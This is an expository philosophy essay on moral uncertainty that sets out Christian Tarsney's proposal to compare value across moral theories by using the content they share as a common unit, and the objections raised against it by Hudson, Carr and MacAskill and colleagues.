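# Christian Tarsney's shared-content proposal for comparing value across moral theories

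## The problem of comparing value across moral theories

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about basic moral principles rather than about facts. *Normative Uncertainty Without Unjustified Value Comparison* (Aboodi, 2022) illustrates the difference with the example of eating fish. Whether fish feel pain is a factual question, but a person could know everything about fish and still not know the answer to the moral question of whether a fish's suffering is as bad in itself as a human's.

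Philosophers who work on moral uncertainty ask how someone who is unsure which moral theory is true should choose. Many answer that the choice should depend both on how likely each theory is to be true and on how much is at stake if it is. The main difficulty is that moral theories seem to have no common unit for measuring the stakes. Christian Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* (2018), offers a partial solution, which is to compare theories that have enough content in common by using what they share as the unit.

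The question is old. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, seventeenth-century Jansenists held that one should avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong, while their Jesuit opponents allowed an act if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. Philosophers took the subject up again in the late twentieth century, and Ted Lockhart's book *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000) drew much more attention to it.

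### Hedging over a meal

Tarsney gives the everyday example of a person who thinks that eating meat is most likely permissible but may well be a grave wrong. Suppose this person has a credence (a degree of belief from 0 to 1) of 0.8 in a theory on which animals do not matter morally, and 0.2 in a theory on which killing them for food is a serious wrong.

In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord use "choiceworthiness" for the strength of the moral reasons for an option according to a theory. On the diner's first theory, the pleasure of the meal gives a slight reason to eat the meat, while on the second there is a strong reason not to. It seems natural to think that the diner has some reason to order something else, and that this reason grows with the diner's credence in the second theory and with how serious the wrong would be. Letting a choice depend on both is called moral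 hedging.

The most straightforward form of moral hedging is maximizing expected choiceworthiness. For each option A, one multiplies its choiceworthiness on each theory by one's credence in that theory, and adds up the results:

EC(A) = C(T₁) × CW₁(A) + C(T₂) × CW₂(A) + … + C(Tₙ) × CWₙ(A)

Here C(T₁) is the credence in the first theory and CW₁(A) is the choiceworthiness of A on that theory. One then picks the option with the highest total. The formula is modelled on expected utility theory, the standard account of how to act when one is unsure of the facts.

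MacAskill and colleagues argue that the burden lies on anyone who wants to treat moral and factual uncertainty differently. They imagine Sophie, who is certain that she should not eat an animal if it is a person, but is unsure whether chickens are persons. She cannot tell whether she is unsure about what chickens can experience or about what it takes to be a person in the moral sense. If factual doubt calls for caution and moral doubt does not, Sophie might need to work hard to classify her doubt before deciding what to eat, which they find bizarre. They also answer the objection that moral truths are necessary and so have no "chance" of being otherwise. The thousandth digit of π is necessary too, but someone who has not worked it out may still sensibly pay up to ten cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the digit is a 7.

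### Why the sum needs a common unit

The numbers in the formula can be derived from a theory's ranking of all options, if the ranking includes gambles between options and meets certain consistency conditions. For example, if a guarantee of B is exactly as good as an even chance of A or C, then B lies halfway between A and C in choiceworthiness. Comparisons like this determine the ratios between differences in choiceworthiness, such as whether one difference is twice as large as another.

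But it determines nothing more. Any set of numbers that fits the ranking will still fit it after one multiplies them all by a positive number or adds a constant to them all. The constant does no harm, since it raises every option's total by the same amount. The multiplication does a great deal of harm, as the diner's case shows. Let eating meat have a choiceworthiness of 1 on the first theory, and let refraining have a choiceworthiness of 0 on both, so that refraining always totals 0. Then:

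- with the wrong of eating meat at −10 on the second theory, eating totals 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−10) = −1.2, and the diner should refrain;
- with the same wrong at −1, eating totals 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, and the diner should eat.

The second theory's ranking of options and gambles is the same in both lines, and only the arbitrary choice of unit differs.

Temperature scales have the same freedom, but we can relate Celsius to Fahrenheit by putting both thermometers in the same water. To use the formula, the diner needs an intertheoretic comparison, a claim about how a difference in value on one theory compares in size with a difference on another. Using such a claim to put two theories' scales into a common unit is called normalization.

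Cases where any such claim looks made up are easy to find. Tarsney describes an agent who can kill one person to save five, and who divides her credence evenly between classical utilitarianism and an absolute prohibition on killing the innocent. Suppose someone claimed that she should kill the one only if doing so would save at least seven. It is hard to see how anyone could establish that the right threshold is seven rather than six or twelve.

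### The case for scepticism

James Hudson argued in 1989 that the problem is not limited to theories as different as those in the killing example. His agent is a consequentialist, certain that acts matter only through the value they produce, but unsure what has value. The agent has credence 0.6 that only pleasure does and credence 0.4 that only self-realization does. One act produces 10 hedons (units of pleasure) and 2 reals (units of self-realization). The other produces 9 hedons and 30 reals.

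If only pleasure has value, the first act is better by one hedon. If only self-realization has value, the second is better by 28 reals. Whether the larger number makes up for the agent's lower credence in the second theory depends on how much a hedon is worth in reals. According to the formula, the second act is better if one hedon is worth less than about 18.7 reals, and the first is better if it is worth more. Hudson replies that the agent cannot have any view about this rate. She is certain that no rate exists, because one of the two goods is worthless whichever theory is true.

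MacAskill and colleagues challenge this verdict with a more extreme choice between the same two goods. Rebecca gives equal credence to pleasure and to self-realization as the measure of a good life. She can have a life of enormous pleasure and almost no self-realization, a life of the opposite kind, or a life with very nearly the full amount of both, missing only one cocktail on the beach and one morning of contemplation. Surely she should choose the third. The example has some force, since it is hard to see how she could go wrong by hedging. But it works because the third life is better at almost any exchange rate between the two goods. It doesn't help with Hudson's original numbers, where the right choice depends on the rate.

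Edward Gracely (1996) was sceptical of such comparisons because a judgement about how bad an act is depends on the measure supplied by a particular theory, and there is no further scale outside the theories for comparing two such judgements. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) thinks the problem is instead the lack of any non-arbitrary exchange rate between theories, because moral theories typically include no statement of how their values compare with those of their rivals. On this view, the lack of an outside scale does not by itself prevent comparison, just as dollars and euros trade at definite rates without a master currency.

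The most general argument is the arbitrary-unit argument, which MacAskill and colleagues credit to a 2015 article by Ittay Nissan-Rozen. According to this argument, to say that one difference in choiceworthiness is as large as another within a theory is to say something about how the theory orders gambles. That ordering leaves the unit open, and there is nothing more to choiceworthiness on a theory than the ordering. So every theory's unit is arbitrary, and it is meaningless to say that one theory's unit is larger than, smaller than or equal to another's.

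If the argument works, it rules out every intertheoretic comparison, including those that seem obvious. Its weak point is the third step, because someone who thinks that a moral theory also includes an account of *why* acts are right or wrong can deny that the theory consists only of its ordering. But they must then explain how that account determines the size of a unit. It is also unclear what fact could make a comparison between two rival theories correct, since at least one of them must be false.

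### What the sceptics would have people do

Sceptics have mostly taken one of two approaches. Gracely advised following the theory most likely to be right. This rule is called My Favourite Theory, and Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended it in detail in 2014. It needs no comparisons of value across theories, and it matches how many people call themselves Kantians or utilitarians and act accordingly.

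The usual complaint is that the rule ignores the stakes. The diner in the example above would eat the meat as long as their credence that doing so is wrong stayed below one half, however terrible the wrong might be. A sceptic can reject this complaint because it assumes that one can compare the stakes.

A second objection does not make this assumption. Someone might have a 2 per cent credence in utilitarianism and a 98 per cent credence in prioritarianism, the view that benefits to the worse off matter more. She is unsure exactly how much more, so the 98 per cent splits into ninety-eight slightly different theories at 1 per cent each. Utilitarianism is then her favourite theory, and she must follow it even when all ninety-eight rivals agree that doing so is wrong. Gustafsson thinks this objection fails because it implicitly relies either on another rule with its own problems or on the idea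 that the ninety-eight theories belong together, in which case one could count them as a single theory.

Gustafsson has nonetheless given up the rule, for a different reason. Suppose you divide your credence evenly between two theories and know that a new paper will soon shift it to 0.6 against 0.4, but not in which direction. If the paper supports the first theory, you will choose between a risky option, worth 5 on the first theory and 1 on the second, and a safe option worth 4 on both. If it supports the second theory, you will face the same choice with the theories' numbers swapped. Under My Favourite Theory, you take the risky option either way. If the first theory is true, there is a 0.6 chance that the paper supports it, so the risky plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while the safe plan is worth 4. The figures are the same if the second theory is true. You therefore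 know in advance that your plan is worse in expectation whichever theory is true. Each calculation uses only one theory's values, so the sceptic about comparisons has no grounds for dismissing it.

The other sceptical option is to ignore moral uncertainty altogether. On this view, which Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden have each defended, what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles and the person's evidence about the facts, not on the person's moral beliefs. Only Hedden relies heavily on the comparison problem. Weatherson objects to caring about rightness as such, and Harman objects that taking moral uncertainty into account would make moral ignorance an excuse. The view's drawback is that it gives the diner little practical guidance. The diner should not eat the meat if animals matter and may eat it if they do not, but does not know whether they matter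 and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, has no easy way to find out.

### Three earlier attempts at a common unit

Not everyone gave up on comparisons. When Tarsney wrote, there were three main proposals for making them, and he rejects them all.

Lockhart's proposal, from 2000, is the simplest. In each choice, it treats the best available option as equally good on every theory and the worst as equally bad, then picks the option with the highest expected value. Lockhart defended this as fair competition among theories, comparing it to an election in which every vote counts the same however strongly the voter feels. Tarsney, following Andrew Sepielli, objects that the rule compares the same two theories inconsistently from one choice to the next, and so can lead someone to knowingly take a course of action that is worse on every theory than another available one. To illustrate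 this with invented numbers, suppose two choices come one after the other and their values add up.

| Choice | Option | Theory 1 (credence 0.6) | Theory 2 (credence 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 30 | 0 |
| First | B | 27 | 1 |
| First | C | 0 | 0 |
| Second | D | 1 | 0 |
| Second | E | 0 | 3 |

In the first choice, Lockhart's rule sets a difference of 30 on Theory 1 equal to a difference of 1 on Theory 2. On a scale from 0 to 1, option A then scores 0.6, and option B scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.94, so B wins. In the second choice, the rule sets a difference of 1 on Theory 1 equal to a difference of 3 on Theory 2, and D beats E by 0.6 to 0.4. Together, B and D are worth 28 on Theory 1 and 1 on Theory 2. A and E together are worth more on both theories, with 30 on Theory 1 and 3 on Theory 2.

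The appeal to fairness does not justify the rule either. It is hard to see how one could be unfair to a theory in the way one can be unfair to a voter, and if little is at stake on some theory in a given choice, the comparison ought to reflect that. Sepielli considered, without endorsing it, a variant that equates the best and worst *conceivable* options, which would at least keep the unit constant. But most consequentialist theories have no best conceivable option, since one could always add more of whatever is good. MacAskill's later idea of equalizing the variance of each theory's values, instead of the range, descends from the same approach.

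Sepielli's own proposal of 2009 looks for places where theories agree. If two theories give the same *ratio* between two differences in value, then according to this proposal the differences themselves are equal in size across the theories. In symbols, for three options A, B and C:

if (CW₁(A) − CW₁(B)) / (CW₁(B) − CW₁(C)) = (CW₂(A) − CW₂(B)) / (CW₂(B) − CW₂(C)), then CW₁(A) − CW₁(B) = CW₂(A) − CW₂(B).

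Two theories can agree on ratios in many cases, but those cases need not all give the same conversion between the theories' units. MacAskill and colleagues show this with utilitarianism and a version of prioritarianism on which the value of a life is the square root of its length in good years. Annie and Betty are both 16, and a drug would give each of them nine more years. On both theories, saving both of them is twice as good as saving one, so the ratios agree and the proposal applies. Saving one of them is worth 25 − 16 = 9 on utilitarianism and √25 − √16 = 1 on prioritarianism, so one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units in this case.

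If Annie and Betty are instead 64, the ratios agree exactly as before. Saving one of them is still worth 9 on utilitarianism, but on prioritarianism it is worth √73 − √64, or about 0.544, so one prioritarian unit equals about 16.5 utilitarian units. (MacAskill and colleagues round 0.544 to 0.5 and get 18.) The answers from the two cases cannot both be right, and Sepielli withdrew the proposal in 2010 because of such inconsistencies.

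In 2006, Jacob Ross suggested that we can infer how moral theories compare from the firm judgements people sometimes have about what it would be rational to do in a particular state of moral uncertainty. Suppose it seems clear that a diner with credence 0.9 that eating meat is harmless and 0.1 that it is wrong has equally good reason to eat it and to refrain. Then 0.9 times the benefit on the first theory must equal 0.1 times the wrong on the second, so the wrong is nine times as large as the benefit.

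This method at least applies to any theories for which we have the necessary judgements. Tarsney doubts that these judgements are reliable. He also objects that even a correct inference would leave the comparison unexplained, which seems to me the more serious problem.

The diner would learn that the wrong is nine times as large as the benefit, but not why the ratio is nine rather than some other number. Hudson and Nissan-Rozen doubt that any such explanation exists, and Ross's method gives them no reason to think otherwise.

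## Tarsney's proposal: using what theories share as the unit

Tarsney begins with a case where it seems easy to give the explanation that Ross's method lacks. Clara is certain that consequentialism is true, that pleasure is good in itself and that pain is bad in itself, but she is unsure whether beauty is also good in itself. She divides her credence between hedonism, on which only pleasure and pain count, and a pluralist theory, on which beauty also counts and has a definite exchange rate with pleasure.

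As in Hudson's example, a hedon is a unit of pleasure. An aestheton is whatever amount of beauty is exactly as good as one hedon according to the pluralist theory. If Clara has credence p in hedonism, the expected value of an option O is

EV(O) = p × hedons(O) + (1 − p) × (hedons(O) + aesthetons(O))

which simplifies to

EV(O) = hedons(O) + (1 − p) × aesthetons(O)

This is the formula for expected choiceworthiness again, with the hedon as the common unit. Pleasure counts in full because it is good on both theories, while beauty counts only in proportion to Clara's credence that it is good.

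Suppose p = 0.6 and Clara can have either 10 hedons and no beauty, or 6 hedons and 12 aesthetons. The first option is worth 10 and the second is worth 6 + 0.4 × 12 = 10.8, so she should choose the second, even though she thinks hedonism is more likely. Under My Favourite Theory, she should choose the first. The two options tie when her credence in hedonism is two-thirds.

Lockhart's rule also favours the first option. The options differ by 4 on hedonism and by 8 on the pluralist theory, and the rule treats these differences as equal. This implies that a hedon is worth twice as much on hedonism as on the pluralist theory, although Clara has no doubts about how good pleasure is. In his doctoral dissertation, *Rationality and Moral Risk*, Tarsney (2017) objects that Lockhart's rule will almost always produce such a mismatch.

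Clara can also be unsure about the exchange rate. Suppose she moves half of her 0.4 credence in pluralism to a theory on which the same unit of beauty is worth half a hedon. Each unit then counts for 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3 hedons, and the second option's expected value falls to 9.6, below that of the first. The method works for any number of theories, even infinitely many, as long as they all agree on the value of pleasure.

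### What the theories must agree about

Tarsney stipulates that the two theories agree on everything about the value of pleasure, including what explains it and how great it is. The result depends heavily on this, so it isn't enough that both count pleasure as good. If a hedon were worth only half as much on the pluralist theory, the first option would be worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 and the second 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 9 = 7.2, which would reverse the choice.

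Tarsney's dissertation defends the assumption that a hedon is worth the same on both theories by comparing Clara to Bob, a utilitarian who doesn't know whether pressing a red button will save five people or kill ten. To work out the expected value, Bob has to assume that pleasure is equally good whether the button saves people or kills them. Nobody would question that assumption, because what the button does has no bearing on how good pleasure is. Tarsney argues that whether beauty is good has no obvious bearing on it either, so anyone who thinks it does owes an explanation.

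The analogy is good but not perfect, since both of Clara's questions are about value. Rebecca Stangl suggested to Tarsney that if pleasure is good because it contributes to a good life, discovering that beauty also contributes might make pleasure matter less. He replies that Clara could still compare her theories, but at a different rate. His reply is right if she knows how much less pleasure would matter, but it is not obvious how she would find out.

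In some cases the assumption fails altogether. Tarsney imagines that Clara's credence in hedonism depends on robust moral realism, the view that some experiences have value whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. She believes that if realism is false, morality can only be the pursuit of whatever people value in a distinctively moral way, which includes beauty as well as pleasure. Both theories count pleasure as good, but they disagree about what it is for pleasure to be good, and there is no obvious reason to think that a hedon has the same value on each. The problem does not arise if her credences about the nature of morality are independent of her credences about beauty.

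This makes the proposal a shared-content account, in which people compare theories using something that both theories assign value to in the same way. A method that uses only the numbers a theory assigns to options would not distinguish Clara's two situations.

### Linking theories that share nothing

Two theories can be comparable even if they have no good in common. Suppose Clara also has some credence in a theory on which only beauty is good. This theory shares no good with hedonism, but each shares a good with the pluralist theory. If a hedon has the same value on hedonism as on pluralism, and an aestheton has the same value on pluralism as on the beauty-only theory, then a hedon on hedonism is worth as much as an aestheton on the beauty-only theory. If several pluralist theories could serve as the link, the comparison requires their exchange rates to be consistent, and they may not be.

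Hudson's agent, as he describes her, cannot use this method. She is certain that either pleasure or self-realization is worthless, so she gives no credence to any theory that values both, and her beliefs include no exchange rate between hedons and reals. But most people who are torn between two goods would give some credence to the idea that both matter.

Suppose she lowers her credences in the two original theories to 0.58 and 0.38, and gives the remaining 0.04 to a theory on which both goods count and one hedon is worth 5 reals. The second act's 28 extra reals are then worth 5.6 hedons, while the first act produces one extra hedon. The second act has the higher expected value, by 0.38 × 5.6 − 0.58 × 1 + 0.04 × 4.6, or about 1.7 hedons. If one hedon were instead worth 50 reals, the first act would have the higher expected value, by about 0.4 hedons. A theory in which she has only 4 per cent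 credence therefore determines which act ranks higher, mostly by setting the exchange rate between the other two.

Some pairs of theories may have no usable link. One of the dissertation's examples is the Kantian value of autonomy and the Buddhist value of recognizing that there is no self. If the first presupposes that selves exist and the second that they do not, no consistent theory can include both. In other cases, a combined theory is possible but treats its two values as incomparable.

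A combined theory might also give one value absolute priority. Tarsney thinks this would probably happen if one combined Kantianism with contractarianism, which bases morality on agreements that serve each party's interests. Someone with credence 0.999 in contractarianism and 0.001 in Kantianism would then have to obey Kantianism whenever the two conflicted. Tarsney accepts this implication up to a point, and hopes a general solution to the problem of tiny probabilities and enormous stakes will make it less severe.

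### David and the probability threshold

Tarsney uses the term "comparability class" for a group of theories whose shared features permit quantitative comparison between them. To show that the idea also applies outside consequentialism, he gives the example of David, who believes in absolute moral prohibitions, such as one on killing the innocent. Someone with this view needs a rule for cases where it is unclear whether an act would break a prohibition. David's rule is that an act is wrong if his credence that it would break one is greater than 0.5.

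Thomas is about to kill ten innocent people, and David can prevent this by killing Thomas. David doesn't know whether Thomas is acting out of malice or is an innocent threat, someone who endangers others through no fault of his own. He is also unsure whether it is permissible to kill an innocent threat to save others. Of the two theories he takes seriously, one allows it and the other forbids it, but both include the 0.5 threshold.

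Suppose David thinks it 0.7 likely that Thomas is innocent and 0.6 likely that killing innocent threats is forbidden, and that these probabilities are independent. Killing Thomas breaks a prohibition only if both are true, which has probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. This is below the threshold, so David may kill him. My Favourite Theory says he may not, because David's favourite theory forbids killing innocent threats, and on that theory a 0.7 chance that Thomas is innocent is too high.

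David accepts a rule about the risk of breaking a prohibition, and the rule does not distinguish between factual and moral sources of risk. He would need a further reason to count only the factual part. But as Tarsney acknowledges in his dissertation, David never compares the size of a value on one theory with the size of a value on another. He is not hedging either, since the stakes play no role in his decision. So the case shows that shared content can settle what to do under moral uncertainty, but it is not an example of the quantitative comparison that defines a comparability class.

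The threshold may also seem arbitrary. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney defends it with an example in which someone may have promised to help a friend paint her house on the day of a big game. Going to the game is worth 20 to this person and painting is worth 5. Keeping a promise ranks above any such personal benefit, and breaking one ranks below. If the chance that they promised is exactly 0.5, the options compare as follows.

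| Chance of an outcome at least as good as | Painting | The game |
|---|---|---|
| breaking a promise | 1 | 1 |
| painting without having promised (5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| seeing the game without having promised (20) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| keeping a promise | 0.5 | 0 |

Painting is at least as likely as the game to reach each level of value, and more likely to reach two of them. It therefore stochastically dominates the game, and it is hard to see what could justify choosing a dominated option. If the chance of having promised were 0.4, painting would no longer dominate, because the game would reach a value of 20 with probability 0.6 and painting with probability 0.4.

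The argument gives a good reason to avoid an act once the risk reaches one half, at least in simple cases with a safe alternative. It does not show that smaller risks are acceptable, and Tarsney allows that stricter requirements might apply. David's permission to kill Thomas at a risk of 0.42 therefore depends on the threshold rule itself.

### Simone and rough comparability

Simone divides her credence between utilitarianism and a sufficientarian theory, on which benefits to people below some threshold of wellbeing count twice as much as benefits to people above it. Both theories value wellbeing, but that alone does not give her a common unit, because the sufficientarian theory might give more weight than utilitarianism to benefits below the threshold, or less weight to benefits above it.

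Tarsney thinks the answer depends on why the theory gives the badly off double weight. If the reason is that deprivation is bad in addition to the unhappiness it involves, then the badly off count for more than they do under utilitarianism, and the well off count the same. If the reason is instead that people who already have enough cannot reasonably demand that others value their wellbeing as much as their own, then the badly off count the same as under utilitarianism, and the well off count for less.

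The theory might also treat the double weight as a brute fact. Tarsney suggests that even then, the badly off plausibly count for at least as much as they do on utilitarianism, and the well off for no more. If r is the value of a benefit to a badly off person on the sufficientarian theory divided by its value on utilitarianism, r would then lie between 1 and 2. He calls this rough comparability.

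It is often enough for a decision. Suppose Simone has equal credence in both theories and can give a benefit of size w to a badly off person or a benefit of size b to a well-off person. The expected values are

- 0.5 × w + 0.5 × r × w for helping the badly off person;
- 0.5 × b + 0.5 × (r/2) × b for helping the well-off person.

Helping the well-off person is better if b/w is greater than (1 + r)/(1 + r/2). This fraction rises from about 1.33 when r is 1 to 1.5 when r is 2. If the well-off person's benefit is more than 1.5 times as large, Simone should help them whatever the value of r. If it is less than 1.33 times as large, she should help the badly off person. Between these two figures, the verdict depends on r and so remains open.

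Simone's case differs from one in which r has a definite value that she does not know. The dissertation describes a similar agent who is unsure whether the weight comes from counting the badly off for more or the well off for less, and who treats these as two theories. With half of his credence in utilitarianism and a quarter in each of those two theories, his cut-off would be 1.25/0.875, or about 1.43. Simone cannot narrow her range in this way if there is no fact about r to be unsure of.

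### Why a few comparisons may be enough

Most people's moral uncertainty is much wider than Clara's or Simone's, and Tarsney concedes that comparability classes may be "few, small, and far between". A sceptic might conclude that hedging fails as a general approach, because it requires people to compare all the theories they find plausible.

He replies, as MacAskill and colleagues do, that treating moral and factual uncertainty differently needs a justification. The comparison problem can't provide one, because some moral theories are comparable and incomparability also arises without moral uncertainty. For example, someone certain of a moral theory on which duties to country and to family are incomparable may have to choose between fighting in a just war and caring for a sick relative. Purely factual uncertainty can cause trouble too. The Pasadena game, a gamble on coin tosses, has no definite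 expected value. Nobody concludes from these cases that investors should stop trying to maximize their expected returns.

Tarsney treats shared content as sufficient for comparison but not necessary. He leaves open whether theories as different as Kantianism and utilitarianism are comparable on some other basis, or whether people should hedge within classes of comparable theories and use another rule between classes.

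MacAskill raised a more technical difficulty in 2013, which Tarsney discusses as "infectious incomparability". If an agent has any credence, however small, that a choice involves incomparable values, the expected values of the options will generally be undefined. Tarsney answers that the problem also arises under factual uncertainty. For example, an investor may have some tiny credence that a choice of shares involves incomparable duties to family and country. Tarsney compares the problem to Pascal's Wager, where a tiny chance of an infinite reward overwhelms every other consideration, and thinks decision theory needs a general solution to both.

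This reply is fair when the credence is tiny. But someone who has read Gracely or Hudson may reasonably have substantial credence that rival theories are incomparable, and Tarsney accepts that a rule for ignoring minuscule probabilities would not help in that case.

### What makes a comparison correct

None of this helps if even Clara's comparison is meaningless, as the arbitrary-unit argument implies. In the dissertation, Tarsney replies that a theory's values need not come from its ranking of gambles. Classical utilitarianism, for example, starts from the value of pleasure and derives the ranking from it. He adds that the argument, applied to people, would imply that one person's slow and agonizing death is no greater a harm than another's mild itch. These replies give good grounds for rejecting the argument, but they do not explain what makes any particular comparison correct.

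Clara has an advantage over Ross's diner because her rate between pleasure and beauty comes from the pluralist theory. That theory may be false, but Tarsney is asking what it is rational for her to do given her beliefs. He thinks it is enough that she has credence in the theory and that some true principle of rationality requires her to maximize expected value where she can.

Moral truths are necessary, so a false theory's values aren't real in any possible situation, which might seem to cause trouble here too. MacAskill and colleagues used the digits of π to answer this problem. The dissertation uses the example of Frederick, a six-year-old utilitarian who sees a runaway trolley heading for 65 people. He can divert it towards a marching band arranged in nine columns of eight, but can't remember whether 9 × 8 is 63 or 72. Since the midpoint is more than 65, he should leave the trolley alone.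 His reasoning seems perfectly sensible, even though it assumes that a life would be worth just as much in the impossible case where 9 × 8 is 63.

The example shows that such assumptions can be reasonable, but not what makes them true. Tarsney suggests, among other things, that questions with no logical bearing on each other are independent by default, and then says that the matter is "best left to the metaphysicians". He also points out that anyone who thinks two theories are incomparable has to explain what makes *that* true.

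### The regress of higher-order principles

If Clara must allow that hedonism might be false, it seems she must also allow that maximizing expected value might be the wrong response to moral uncertainty. She would then need a further principle for handling that doubt, another for doubts about the further principle, and so on without end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brian Weatherson considers this regress fatal to the project of finding rational principles for moral uncertainty.

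In the 2018 paper, Tarsney replies that the regress does not arise within a comparability class. If every theory in the class implies that one should maximize expected value, then that principle is certain given that one of those theories is true. But this reply works only within a class, and only if its theories share a principle that covers moral uncertainty. As the dissertation notes, a hedonist theory might instead imply that one should maximize expected pleasure, and a pluralist theory that one should maximize expected pleasure and beauty. Neither principle covers what Clara should do when she is unsure which theory is true.

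In *Metanormative Regress* (2024), Tarsney argues that at least one principle of rationality must apply to people whether or not they believe it, and he proposes maximizing expected choiceworthiness. This requires comparing value across theories, for which he now recommends a universal scale account instead. On this account, all theories place options on one scale of value that exists independently of them. His dissertation had criticized MacAskill's version of the account, arguing that even if such a scale exists, rival theories need not be referring to it.

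## Whether shared content explains the comparison

Clara's two theories agree about pleasure, so pleasure can serve as their common unit. Jennifer Rose Carr, in *Normative Uncertainty without Theories* (2020), objects that such agreement can lead to a contradiction when there are three theories. MacAskill and colleagues, who call shared-content accounts "common ground accounts", discuss the same difficulty. Their example is an agent with a credence of one third in each of the theories below. An epistemon is a unit of knowledge.

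- On Theory 1, only pleasure and knowledge are good, and 1 hedon is worth 1 epistemon.
- On Theory 2, only knowledge and beauty are good, and 1 epistemon is worth 1 aestheton.
- On Theory 3, only beauty and pleasure are good, and 1 aestheton is worth 2 hedons.

Each pair of theories has one good in common. Suppose that a unit of the common good is always worth the same on both theories in the pair. Then a hedon on Theory 1 is worth one epistemon, which is worth one aestheton on Theory 2. But an aestheton is worth two hedons on Theory 3, and a hedon is worth the same on Theory 3 as on Theory 1. The supposition therefore implies that one hedon on Theory 1 is worth two hedons on Theory 1.

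The agent can avoid the contradiction by giving up one of the three agreements, but what she should do then depends on which one she gives up. The table shows the expected value of one unit of each good, with the value of a hedon on Theory 1 set at 1.

| Agreement given up | One hedon | One epistemon | One aestheton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Beauty | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Knowledge | 2/3 | 1 | 4/3 |

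Suppose she can have either 5 hedons or 4 epistemons. She should choose the pleasure if she gives up the agreement about beauty, and the knowledge if she gives up either of the others.

In his 2018 paper, Tarsney allows comparisons through linking theories only if their exchange rates are consistent, which excludes cases like this one. But Carr's conclusion is more general. Theories 1 and 3 seem to agree about pleasure just as Clara's theories do. If their agreement is not enough to make a hedon worth the same on both, it is unclear why the agreement between Clara's theories should be. A consistency requirement excludes the cases where the method fails, but it does not explain why the method works in the remaining cases.

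### Independence as a default

Tarsney had already considered a three-theory case in his dissertation, at Andrew Sepielli's suggestion. He answers by extending the argument from Bob's red button to all three goods. He argues that the value of each does not depend on which other things are good, unless the agent has some further belief that explains why it does.

If all three goods are independent, the exchange rates on any two of the theories determine the rate on the third. The rates on Theories 1 and 2 imply that an aestheton is worth one hedon on Theory 3, but the agent believes that it is worth two, so she cannot treat all three goods as independent. She might think that pleasure matters only half as much alongside beauty as alongside knowledge, which would remove the contradiction and put her in the top row of the table. If she has no belief of this kind, on Tarsney's view the fault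 lies with her beliefs and not with the method.

This is a fair answer to Carr. If three normally reliable witnesses give statements that cannot all be true, that does not mean one should never believe a witness whom nobody contradicts. Similarly, agreement between two theories might justify a comparison unless something counts against it. Aboodi suggests a similar repair, letting the significance of such agreement depend on the agent's evidence, including her intuitions. But when witnesses conflict, one can usually investigate which of them is mistaken, and it is much less clear what the agent could investigate to decide which row of the table to use.

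Tarsney also argues that an ideally rational Clara must have some view about independence. He models such an agent as dividing her credence among complete theories of the world, which settle every question she can formulate. Each of Clara's theories must therefore include a claim about how the value of a hedon if beauty is good compares with its value if beauty is not good. The two values might be equal, or one might be half the other. Their ratio might lie between a half and two, with no more precise answer. Or they might be incomparable. Only incomparability would prevent her from hedging, so a sceptic has to argue that she should believe the values are incomparable. Tarsney finds it hard to see what would lead someone to give that claim much credence.

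### Whether the default begs the question

MacAskill and colleagues accept that this defence removes the inconsistency, but they reply that Tarsney is now begging the question. He makes his account consistent by requiring people to have beliefs about how theories compare, which the sceptic thinks they need not have. MacAskill and colleagues also think that he misunderstands the task, which is to explain why comparisons hold when they do. Showing that a belief in incomparability is no better justified isn't enough. They compare this to answering someone who doubts that the external world exists. A good answer would help us understand how we know that we have hands, not just point out that we have no better reason to think we are brains in vats.

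How much this matters depends on what the sceptic claims. Hudson and Nissan-Rozen deny that these comparisons are possible at all. A single agent who can reasonably make one is a counterexample, even if other agents could reasonably decline to. In the 2018 paper, Tarsney sets out to show only that there is such an agent, and he does not claim to have proved that Clara is rationally required to maximize expected value. As he points out in his dissertation, one could stipulate that Clara believes in independence. The sceptic would then have to show that her belief is confused or unreasonable, not just that she didn't need to hold it.

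The rejoinder is a stronger objection to the claim that shared content *explains* comparisons, which was supposed to be the proposal's advantage over Ross's. If a hedon is worth the same on both of Clara's theories, the pluralist exchange rate explains how much weight she should give to beauty. But the fact that both theories count pleasure as good does not explain why a hedon is worth the same on both, since Theories 1 and 3 also both count pleasure as good. The explanation has to come from independence, and Tarsney gives reasons to believe in independence without settling what makes it true.

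### Amplified theories and the universal scale

MacAskill and colleagues try to supply the missing explanation. They begin with a woman who thinks that everyone's welfare matters, but that her friends' and family's welfare matters more because of her relationship with them. She then becomes convinced that everyone's welfare matters equally, and sees two ways this could be true. On Benthamite utilitarianism, relationships add no value, so her friends and family matter less than she thought. On kinship utilitarianism, she has a morally important relationship with every human being, so strangers matter more than she thought.

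To use invented numbers, suppose she originally valued a benefit at 3 if it went to a friend and 1 if it went to a stranger. The benefit is worth 1 on Benthamite utilitarianism and 3 on kinship utilitarianism, whoever receives it. The two theories rank all options and gambles identically, but every difference in value is three times as large on kinship utilitarianism, which makes it an amplified version of the Benthamite theory.

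If a theory were only its ordering, Benthamite utilitarianism and kinship utilitarianism would be the same theory. MacAskill and colleagues argue that they are distinct because they explain differently why it is good to help people. They also make different feelings fitting. The woman might be disappointed to learn that Benthamite utilitarianism is true, whereas learning that kinship utilitarianism is true might give her a sense of connection with people she has never met.

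The two theories can also lead to different decisions. Suppose she has a credence of 0.2 in utilitarianism and 0.8 in a theory on which breaking a promise in order to provide the benefit would be a wrong of size 0.5. The wrong then counts for 0.4. The benefit counts for 0.2 if her utilitarianism is Benthamite and for 0.6 if it is the kinship version, so she should break the promise only if she holds the kinship version.

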